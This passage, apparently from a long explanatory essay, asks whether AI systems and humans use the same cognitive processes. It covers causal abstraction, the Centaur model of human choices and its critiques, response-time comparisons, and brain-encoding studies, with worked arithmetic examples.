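- **Formation:** the work changes the solver, who then approaches the next problem differently.

Two systems are equivalent to the extent that they share these features, regardless of how each produces them. To measure this, Richardson and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tasks and scoring a record of how they worked. One task would be a problem that seems to have a single answer but does not include enough information to determine one. A solver that points this out would score higher than one that answers confidently.

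They also assessed nine kinds of AI agent, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Coding agents try things and change their plans when a test fails. But none of the nine kinds frames its own problem, and none really returns to a problem over time, because what carries over is stored in notes the agent reads back, not in the agent itself.

By this standard, the pupil belongs with the abacus user and not with the circuit, because both people struggled to learn their methods and could notice a badly worded question, while the circuit does neither. But the standard has little to do with addition. A practised pupil adds 36 and 59 without revising anything or wondering whether the problem is worthwhile, and so shows no more of the seven features during the sum than the circuit does. Process equivalence is better suited to comparing how systems approach open-ended work than to finding out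 how they exercise a particular ability. Two systems could also share all seven features and still use completely different steps from each other on every attempt.

The rule about notes shows how much depends on what counts as part of the solver. The pupil keeps the carried 1 on paper, and the abacus user keeps whole numbers on the rods. People would still say that both are carrying, and an agent's notes might likewise count as part of the agent.

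### Scoring a model against a theory

The cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto introduced the Minimal Cognitive Grid in 2021 to score how plausible a system is as a model of human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, which Lieto co-wrote, sets out a version with formulas. This version rates a system on how far its inner workings follow a theory of human thought, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how closely its performance matches people's.

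To rate the inner workings, a researcher takes a psychological theory and lists the mechanisms that it requires. Each mechanism gets a weight according to its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The structural score, *S*, is the total weight of the mechanisms that the system really has. The grid treats the rest as merely functional, meaning that the system does the job in some other way. It then calculates a ratio, in which the 0.01 is there to avoid division by zero:

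functional/structural ratio = (1 − *S*) / (*S* + 0.01)

A ratio below 1 suggests a fairly human-like structure. Suppose a theory of how pupils add requires four mechanisms, each with a weight of 0.25: carrying from column to column, using base ten, starting with the smallest column, and recalling sums such as 6 + 9. The abacus user has the first two, so *S* is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.98. The circuit carries and starts with the smallest column, so its ratio is the same. If base ten instead has a weight of 0.4 and starting with the smallest column has a weight of 0.1, the ratio is 0.53 for the abacus user and 1.81 for the circuit.

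The weights have to come from a researcher's theory, not from the grid, so two researchers with different theories may rank the same systems differently. Using the grid is still better than relying on a vague impression of likeness, because each researcher has to write down what they are counting and how much it matters.

The performance score depends on accuracy, kinds of error and speed. A system loses marks for being either more or less accurate than people, so the circuit loses marks for never failing to carry. The generality score gives half its weight to senses and movement, so a text-only system cannot score above 0.5 out of 1. The overall score gives a weight of 0.5 to the inner workings and 0.25 each to generality and performance. This weighting is reasonable if the question is how well a whole system models a person, but it makes less sense for a single ability, because how the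 abacus user adds has nothing to do with what else that person can do.

### Intervening on the steps

*Causal abstraction* tests for a shared step by changing it and observing the effect. The researcher writes down a simple procedure that the system might be following and matches each step to a part of the system. If the match is right, changing a part should have the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

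Geiger and colleagues state the condition formally. Let *L* be the detailed system, *H* the simple procedure, and *i* an intervention that forces some part of *L* to have a particular value. Two translations connect them: ω turns an intervention on *L* into one on *H*, and τ turns the values of the parts of *L* into values for the steps of *H*. "Run" means letting a system carry on to the end and recording all its values. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

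τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

Intervening on the system and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the procedure.

For the adders, let *H* be a procedure with one intermediate step, *C*, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the ones total, and the rest is the sum of the tens digits and *C*. For 36 and 59, *C* is 1 and the procedure gives 95. If someone forces *C* to be 0, it gives 85.

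| System | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure *H* | set *C* to 0 | 85 |
| Pupil | rub out the small 1 above the tens | 85 |
| Abacus user | stop the user adding the extra bead to the tens rod | 85 |
| Circuit | hold the carry into the column worth 64 at 0 | 31 |

The pupil passes, assuming that the pupil relies on the written 1 instead of remembering it. The abacus user also passes. The match also holds when a carry is added where there was none: 32 and 54 make 86, but writing a small 1 above the tens, or adding an extra bead to the tens rod, changes the answer to 96. The circuit fails whichever wire is chosen, because changing a single carry in it always changes the answer by a power of two, not by ten as changing *C* does.

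A more detailed procedure fits the abacus user but not the pupil. This procedure first adds the tens digits, 3 and 5, to get 8, and then adds *C*. The abacus user's tens rod shows 8 before the extra bead goes up, and changing it to 7 at that moment makes the final answer 85. The pupil adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and then adds 5 to get 9, so no stage of the pupil's work corresponds to the 8.

Causal abstraction therefore makes the level of description explicit. The pupil and the abacus user share the mechanism described by *H*, but not the one described by the more detailed procedure. Anyone who prefers a different level can write down a procedure at that level and test it instead.

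Researchers can apply the same test to trained networks. Geiger and colleagues describe a task from animal psychology in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces are alike because both pairs match. Two different shapes and two different faces are alike because neither pair does. The obvious procedure is to decide whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this task and looked for that procedure inside it.

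They did this with *interchange interventions*, in which researchers copy part of a network's activity on one input and insert it while the network processes another. No group of units corresponded to either of the intermediate results. But when they combined the activations in a layer into new quantities (mathematically, a rotation of the layer's vector), they found quantities that did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the match is exact if the network gives the answer the procedure predicts after every such swap, and approximate if it does so after only some of them. For large language models, researchers usually aim for an approximate match.

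The test is much harder to use on brains, partly because researchers can rarely change one thing at a time in a brain, and partly because they don't know what its parts are. With an abacus, the beads obviously matter and the colour of the frame does not. Grujičić and Illari explain in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics* that experiments allow many ways of dividing the brain into parts and what it does into operations. Researchers can be more confident in both divisions if they can show which part carries out which operation. Until then, whether a network and a brain seem to share a mechanism can depend on the researcher's choice of similarity measure.

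### Whether real ability has to be human-like

A machine may be able to add even if it uses different steps from a person. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) accuse some critics of *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model that matches human performance using a substantially different strategy must lack a general solution and therefore real competence.

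They also use addition as their example. A model that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no human uses that procedure, whereas a model that looks up memorised answers is not, because it fails on any sum that is not in its memory. By this reasoning, competence depends on how far a procedure generalises, so the adding circuit is as competent as the pupil for any numbers that fit its columns, although it works in binary.

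Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard for judging language models, because people are the only beings who indisputably think with language and the models learned from what people wrote. They reply that researchers have to start by looking for human abilities, because those are the ones they know, but should be ready to revise their categories as they learn how the models work. A model might turn out to have abilities that do not neatly match any human one.

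They also warn against building facts about the brain into the definition of an ability. If "adding" meant adding with neurons, no computer could add, and no experiment would be needed to show it. They therefore think the debate should be about algorithms rather than physical implementation.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a model cannot really do something because it does it differently. It does not count against the claim that the mechanisms differ, and Millière and Rathkopf themselves allow that they may. The same distinction applies to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, which argues against calling most current AI systems "cognitive" because their inner workings are unlike people's. That position would be chauvinism if it meant that the systems lack real abilities. But the paper is mainly about whether they can help explain human thought, and for that purpose it matters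 whether they work as people do.

### When everything matches everything

More systems count as matching when the rules for matching them are looser. Putnam argued in 1988, and the philosopher John Searle in 1992, that on a simple account of what counts as computing, almost anything carries out almost any computation. Suppose a rock warms in the sun for three minutes. Someone could label its state in the first minute "writes 5", in the second "carries 1" and in the third "writes 9", and conclude that the rock has added 36 and 59.

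David Chalmers replied that a real computation must also have the right parts, connected in the right way. If the sum had been 32 and 54, the pupil would not have carried, but the rock would have been the same because the numbers have no effect on it. Causal abstraction includes this requirement because it compares what would happen under many different interventions.

That rules out the rock, but it may not be enough for neural networks, as the adding circuit shows. No single wire acts as a decimal carry, but someone can remove the decimal carry from 36 + 59, and so get 85 instead of 95, by controlling several wires at once. They have to hold the carries into the 2 and 8 columns at 1, and those into the 4 and 16 columns at 0. To do the same for 15 + 15, and get 20 instead of 30, they have to set all four wires the opposite way. With a table of the right settings for every sum, the circuit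 would behave as if it had a decimal carry, but the decimal arithmetic would be in the table, not in the circuit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it, if there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be. The proof also assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

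In practice, researchers could match even networks that do not solve the task to an algorithm that does. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Using a complicated translation between the two, they matched language models to a simple algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, although the models had random weights and had learned nothing. They measured the accuracy on sentences they had not used to find the translation, so a test on new sentences of the same form would not have exposed the problem.

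The proof does not apply if we allow only simple translations, such as the rotation that worked for the pairs of objects. But there is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways, which a simple translation would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple translations can mislead too. The paper describes an imagined language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a unit that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no effect on anything else. Suppose another quantity is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" whenever this quantity is above 0. A researcher now takes activity from a sentence about a woman and copies into a sentence about a man only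 the part that lies along the diagonal between the two quantities. This raises both by 1, so the second quantity becomes +0.5 and the model writes "are". The result wrongly suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call such a false match a parasite feature and found examples in trained language models, including in two-digit addition. They conclude that a system that follows a procedure must respond to interventions as the procedure predicts, but that responding this way does not prove the system follows it.

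Geiger and colleagues accept that every network implements every suitable algorithm if any translation is allowed. They would keep this broad sense of "implement" because even a contrived translation gives someone control over the system. But they deny that every implementation explains what a system does. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, a child who can compare shapes and faces by checking each pair should be able to do the same with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used only simple translations to find a language model's intermediate steps, and could then better predict how the model would handle variants of the task.

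This separates the pupil's carry from the one in the table of wire settings. Someone who thinks the pupil carries in base ten can predict, without seeing the pupil add three-digit numbers, that rubbing out a 1 above the hundreds will make the answer 100 too small, but nobody can use the table to predict anything about a sum that is not in it. This still does not give one correct level of description, because people can make good predictions from both a coarse procedure and a detailed one.

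## Whether matching human behaviour shows matching processes

Researchers can rarely change a single step in someone's thinking to see what happens, so they mostly compare people and machines by their behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took this comparison further than most with the language model Centaur. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model, on records of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Each record is a text containing the instructions and what one participant saw and chose on every trial. Training adjusted a small number of added weights so that the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

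### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. A model's score is the average of −ln *p* across trials, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the response the participant chose, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64% for the chosen response), the original Llama 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

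Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data, including one with a new cover story and one with a different number of options. On questions based on the US law school admission test, it typically gave people's answers a probability of 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. Its training had included no logical reasoning of this kind, so some of what it learned carried over, though not very much.

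Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as having "human-like characteristics" and as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but they leave turning it into such a theory to future research. Their institute, Helmholtz Munich, makes a stronger claim in its headline, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

### The two-step task

Binz and colleagues rely heavily on the two-step task, which psychologists designed to reveal how people learn, not just how well. In one version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's usual planet otherwise. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure. The chances of treasure drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

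Suppose a player picks ship 1, which usually flies to the red planet. This time it flies to the blue planet, where an alien gives the player treasure. The player might pick ship 1 again because it led to treasure. Or the player might reason that the blue planet is now worth visiting and pick ship 2, which usually goes there. Psychologists call repeating a rewarded choice *model-free* learning, and using knowledge of where the ships go *model-based* learning.

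A model-free learner keeps a value for each ship and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. If ship 1 has a value of 0.5 and leads to treasure, which counts as 1, a learner that moves the value a fifth of the way raises it to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A model-based learner works out each ship's value from the planets. If the best alien on the red planet has treasure 40% of the time and the best on the blue planet 60%, ship 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and ship 2 is worth 0.54.

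The two kinds of learner tend to make different choices only after an unusual flight:

| What happened with ship 1 | Model-free learner picks | Model-based learner picks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | ship 1 | ship 1 |
| Usual planet, no treasure | ship 2 | ship 2 |
| Other planet, treasure | ship 1 | ship 2 |
| Other planet, no treasure | ship 2 | ship 1 |

Some people play in a mostly model-free way, some in a mostly model-based way, and some mix the two. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play whole games with its own earlier choices as input, its play varied across games in the same way.

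This is better evidence about process than a good score, because Centaur reproduces a pattern that psychologists use to work out which procedure a person is using. But Centaur's training data included people playing the spaceship version. It could have learned what model-based play looks like without combining the ships' routes with the value of the planets.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* concludes that Centaur does not combine them, and on its Minimal Cognitive Grid credits Centaur with only one of the four mechanisms the paper requires for the task. The paper bases this on Centaur's design and does not trace what happens inside the model. Centaur's weights stay fixed during a game, but its activations change with every new trial and might track values that nobody programmed it to represent.

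### Similar scores without training on people's choices

The LAPITHS researchers also tested whether other language models could predict people's choices in the two-step task without being fine-tuned on psychology experiments. They gave five models a document about the task's rewards and compared the models' choices with 300 human decisions. They could not read the probabilities the models assigned to each choice, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the model agreed with the person.

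| System | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |

The scores for Centaur, Llama 3.1 and the specialised model come from the 2025 study, which used a version of the task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Four of the five new models did significantly worse than Centaur. The difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur could be due to chance. The researchers call these comparisons approximate because they estimated probabilities differently from Binz and colleagues and had to infer how much Centaur's scores varied.

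A more serious doubt is that the models may have had information that people did not. Players choose before they see the current trial's reward, but the document included information about it. When the researchers removed that information, the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the score for guessing.

Even a fair tie would show only that a system can match people without training on their choices in these experiments. Showing that a system can match people without human-like steps would require knowing that the other models lack such steps, and the researchers did not trace those models' steps either.

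### Removing the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested what Centaur relies on by removing parts of the record. They found that it could beat specialised models even with no description of the task, and concluded that much of its advantage came from patterns in the sequence of people's choices.

Such patterns can be enough to predict choices fairly well. If participants repeat their previous choice 70% of the time, someone who knew only this, and always gave a repeat a 70% chance, would score 0.61. That is as good as the specialised model in the table above, and it requires no knowledge of the task's spaceships, planets or treasure.

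Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it fits human behaviour best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or the misleading command, and on two tasks when it had only the choices. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

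However, Centaur's fit became significantly worse in every condition, so it was using some of what was removed. The misleading command is also a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur's task is to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the record showed that the participant did not always answer "J". A person given the same task would also do well to ignore the command.

Richardson and colleagues report that slightly rewording a task can stop Centaur's behaviour from matching people's, when the new wording changes what the task means to people but not to Centaur. This is stronger evidence of a difference in process than Centaur's success without instructions, because people and Centaur respond differently to the same change.

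Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, partly defend this kind of model. They fine-tuned smaller language models on the same records and removed information in stages, using 27 experiments and eight of their models. They measured how much of the improvement over guessing survived:

share kept = (score for guessing − score after removal) / (score for guessing − original score)

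When Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, an average of 84% of the improvement over guessing remained. For example, guessing between two options scores 0.693, where lower is better, so a model whose score rises from 0.493 to 0.525 keeps 0.168 / 0.2, or 84%, of its improvement. When they also replaced the content of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the average fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices, it was −26%.

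They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were unrelated to each other, and shuffling barely affected the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did affect the predictions, as it should.

These results count against the idea that such models generally just continue a sequence of choices. The scores below zero are harder to interpret, because a model may make confident mistakes when a record is unlike anything in its training data. Oh and Gobet tested their own models, not Centaur, but what participants saw and were told probably affects Centaur's predictions too.

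A model can use the right information without using it as people do. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could predict new participants in familiar experiments as well as their 70-billion-weight version of Centaur. Larger models did better only on unfamiliar experiments. If systems of such different sizes predict people equally well, a good fit does little to narrow down the mechanism. Oh and Gobet say their models explain nothing about how people choose. They suggest using the models to estimate how predictable people are, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories miss.

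### The ascription fallacy

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* defines the *ascription fallacy* as treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms, and then explaining the machine's performance with theories about people. A theory of how birds flap their wings does not explain how an aeroplane stays up. Similarly, choices that look model-based do not show that Centaur works out values as a model-based learner would.

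Matching behaviour can be some evidence of matching processes, but it is not enough to show them. By the mimicry argument, a match between Centaur and people is weaker evidence than a match between two people, because training rewarded Centaur for matching human behaviour.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), a critique by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the team found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very unlike people's. O'Grady (2025) reports that it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. People find it hard to remember a long list of digits, but Centaur can look back at everything in its input. A memory experiment that stays within human limits might never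 reveal this difference.

The critique's final objection is that even perfect prediction would explain nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) agrees and argues that, because Centaur proposes no mechanism, it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published. But Binz and colleagues had anticipated some of the study's objections in the original paper. To show that Centaur does more than continue a person's sequence of choices, they had it play games from start to finish. On a two-option task that measures exploration, it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

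Centaur does not predict all behaviour equally well. In one experiment, participants guessed the moves of either people or an artificial player whose moves had matching statistics. Both the participants and Centaur were better at guessing human moves. Centaur got 64% of the human moves right, but only 35% of the artificial player's.

Binz and colleagues recall that early supporters of unified models feared an "attack of the killer bees" from specialists. Those supporters proposed a decathlon of ten experiments in which rival models would compete. By Binz and colleagues' count, Centaur has won the equivalent of sixteen decathlons. These wins are good evidence that Centaur predicts people well, but more wins of the same kind would not show how it does so.

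### Shared errors and the content of arguments

Some kinds of behaviour are more informative about a system's processes than its accuracy is. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that a match between model and human behaviour supports a claim about mechanism only if the test separates rival theories. They also recommend comparing several models that differ in known ways, to find out which features a match depends on. A model may fit human data well on average and still fail on the few conditions that motivated the experiment.

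Errors are often useful for judging whether matching behaviour comes from matching processes, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose two students take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both get 30 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would miss about 9 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer on about 3. If they gave the same wrong answer on 25, there would have to be some connection.

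Two students who make the same mistakes might reason the same way, but a teacher would probably suspect copying. The same problem arises with a model that learned from human answers. Like people, Centaur mixes model-free and model-based play, and this counts as a shared error pattern because people who play in a model-free way earn less than they could. But Centaur's training data included people's errors. Shared errors would be stronger evidence of matching processes in a system trained without examples of them.

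The effect of content on reasoning is also informative. Consider the argument "All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. Therefore, whales are mammals." Many people accept it because the conclusion is true. The conclusion is easily seen not to follow when the argument is about lizards instead of whales, although the form is the same. Anyone who checked only the form would treat the two arguments alike.

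Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that language models also reason better when the content supports the correct answer. This counts against the idea that the models apply purely formal rules, but it does not show what they do instead. A person might accept the whale argument because its conclusion is believable, and so skip checking it. A language model might make the same mistake without skipping a step, because "whales are mammals" is common in its training text.

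### How long problems take

Pylyshyn regarded response times as important evidence for strong equivalence. If two systems take the same steps, problems that need more steps should take longer in both. The relevant measure is how the time changes from one problem to another, as in Sternberg's experiment on scanning a memorised list. The times themselves can differ, since a computer may run the same procedure much faster.

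Binz and colleagues tested Centaur against almost four million response times. They used Hick's law, which states that people take longer to respond when a choice is more uncertain. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1 bit when two options are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models.

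This need not be evidence about steps, because entropy is calculated only from the probabilities of the choices, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out. If Centaur predicts well how people's choices will vary, it will also predict their response times, provided that Hick's law holds for people. Centaur itself does not take longer over a difficult choice, because it processes the text through the same number of layers whether the options are equally likely or one is almost certain.

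Models that write out their reasoning allow a more direct comparison, because they can write more on harder problems. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared the length of this reasoning with human response times on seven kinds of problem. The models tended to write longer reasoning for problems that took people longer. The kinds of problem that took people longer on average also took the models more tokens.

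The models had not trained on people's response times, so this match is less likely than the match with Centaur's choices to come from direct copying. But it is still weak evidence of shared steps, because many different procedures may take longer on a difficult problem. For example, the two sorting programs from the start use different steps, but their times rise together on lists in reverse order, because both need 45 comparisons for 10 items and 4,950 for 100.

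When a list is already in order, a sorting program that inserts items needs far fewer comparisons than some other sorting programs. A good test of whether people and machines follow the same steps would likewise use problems on which rival procedures require different patterns of effort. A general correlation between difficulty and time doesn't distinguish between these procedures.

Shah and colleagues add reasons to be careful with a model's written reasoning. Its length may depend on the format of the answer, and it may leave out what led to the answer. Sometimes the answer is present in the model's internal activity before the model writes any reasoning, so the written reasoning may not contain the steps that led to it. They also note that larger language models do not always predict people's reading times better than smaller ones, which suggests that a model can get better at predicting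 text without processing it more like people do.

Pylyshyn did not regard timing as conclusive even for people. In experiments on mental imagery, people who picture a map take longer to move their attention between places that are farther apart. Some psychologists took this as evidence that people scan a picture in their minds. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer distances take longer to cross, and may reproduce those times when they imagine the task. If so, the times reflect what people know about distance, not the mechanism they use to imagine it. A model that had learned how long people take on different problems could produce a human-like pattern of times for a similar reason.

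### How closely current models match people

Behaviour can also count against a shared process, and large differences between models and people remain. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 language models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or what someone meant. The models dated from April 2024 to April 2026. Most of these questions have no correct answer, so the study measured how closely the models' average responses followed people's.

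Their measure, R², is 1 if the averages rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. To find out how high a score was realistic, they also split the human participants into random halves and compared them:

| Experiments with | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, and the model resembled people more in the experiments where it did relatively well. This suggests that models don't differ from people because they reason better. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini, so poor human data cannot explain most of the gap between Gemini and people.

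Larger models generally matched people better. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer models did not match people consistently better than older ones. Training after the initial stage may make models behave less like people. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and other researchers that found this effect regardless of model size or family.

The averages combine experiments in which Gemini matched people almost perfectly with others in which it hardly matched them at all, even when both came from the same paper. This fits the view that the answer depends on the ability, though the study groups experiments by topic and does not yet show in which abilities Gemini matches people.

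Answers can differ for reasons other than different steps. Two people who use the same procedure may answer differently because they have different beliefs, and a model may do badly with video because it cannot make out what is happening. But a system that gives different answers from people is not weakly equivalent to them on that task, and so cannot be strongly equivalent either. Behaviour can therefore rule out strong equivalence more easily than establish it. Wu and colleagues did not include response times, so their study provides little evidence about whether the steps match when the answers do.

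### What mathematical results can show

Mathematics provides a different kind of behavioural evidence, because researchers can compare finished results. For example, they could compare how often people and AI systems settle open problems by finding counterexamples.

Many conjectures are claims that every object of some kind has a certain property, so a single object without it disproves the conjecture. If AI worked mainly by trying huge numbers of objects, one might expect counterexamples to make up a larger share of its results than of people's.

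If the shares turned out to be similar, that would remove one reason to think that AI does mathematics very differently from people. But the mix of results depends on the problems as well as on who solves them. Suppose there are 100 conjectures and 20 are false. Anyone who settles all of them will disprove 20 and prove 80, so two solvers could have the same mix of results even if they work in completely different ways.

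Nor does the type of result reveal how someone found it. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this with four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

They found the numbers by a computer search. If someone had found them through a new insight into fifth powers, the equation would have been the same and would still have counted as one counterexample. Proofs usually contain more of the reasoning, but like the other traces of thinking that Richardson and colleagues describe, they leave out most of the failed attempts, where a mathematician and a machine might differ most.

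## Whether similarity to brain recordings shows a shared mechanism

People and machines can reach the same answer through different steps, so researchers also compare what happens inside them. They show a person or a monkey the same pictures or sentences that they give to a model, record the brain's activity, and check how closely it resembles the model's.

Each kind of recording has its own limits. Electrodes inside the brain can detect the firing of one neuron or a small group, but people rarely have them except for medical reasons. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. It measures them in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*, each containing a great many neurons. EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, registers changes within thousandths of a second but mixes signals from large parts of the brain.

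Nobody knows which neuron corresponds to which unit in a network, so researchers either predict one system's activity from the other's or compare which items produce similar activity in each system.

### Fitting a formula from units to neurons

An *encoding model* is a formula that predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and a researcher records one neuron while a monkey looks at five pictures. The researcher fits the formula to two of the pictures and keeps the other three back to test it:

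| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Neuron (spikes per second) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 1 | 40 | used for fitting |
| Bear | 1 | 2 | 50 | used for fitting |
| Car | 3 | 1 | 46 | 50 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 26 | 20 |
| Zebra | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |

The formula 10A + 20B fits the neuron's responses to the apple and the bear exactly. On the three test pictures, its squared errors are 16, 36 and 0, which add up to 52. Guessing the neuron's average of 44 every time would give a total of 584. The formula therefore explains 1 − 52/584, or 91%, of the variation in the neuron's responses to the test pictures. This kind of score measures *forward predictivity*.

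Real networks have thousands of units, so many different sets of weights would fit a small number of pictures perfectly. Researchers usually use *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, and they always test the formula on new data. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), for example, used fMRI data from nine runs. The researchers fitted a formula for each voxel to eight runs, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until every run had been used as the test. They then gave each voxel the score of the language-model layer that predicted it best.

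Neurons do not respond in exactly the same way each time a stimulus is repeated, so even a perfect model could not predict a recording perfectly. Many studies estimate this noise from repeated recordings and adjust the model's score for it.

### Comparing which items each system treats as alike

*Representational similarity analysis* resembles the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used for networks, but it takes in every pair of items. The researcher ranks the pairs by how alike each system's responses to them are, and checks whether the two rankings agree. Here is a made-up example with three sentences:

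| Pair of sentences | Brain | Model that only counts words | Model that tracks who did what |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the kitten" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased the kitten" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The model that tracks who did what ranks the pairs exactly as the brain does, so the correlation between the rankings is 1. The correlation is 0 for the model that only counts words. If the researcher had compared sentences about dogs with sentences about tax law, both models would probably have done well, because the words alone would have separated the topics.

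### Early successes and the order of the layers

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to categorise pictures, without using brain data. They then used linear regression to predict recordings from three visual areas in macaques, as the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes. The regressions explained roughly half of the variation in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, which helps monkeys and people recognise objects.

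In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did a similar comparison of dozens of language models. The best models predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise in some brain recordings of people processing sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. These results fit the contravariance principle, since nobody had trained the models to resemble a brain.

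Space Daily's *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language* (2026) describes a later study of the order of processing, led by Ariel Goldstein of the Hebrew University. It used recordings from nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. The participants listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers compared the timing of their brain activity with each layer of a language model that processed the same words. The model's early layers matched the earliest brain responses, and its deeper layers matched later activity in regions such as Broca's area, which is important for language.

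The match between deeper layers and later brain activity is better evidence about mechanism than a high overall score, because the order of steps is part of a mechanism. If the two systems had nothing in common, there would be no reason to expect this match. BFHU's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI* suggests that the brain may build meaning through a similar step-by-step hierarchy rather than through simple rule-based operations.

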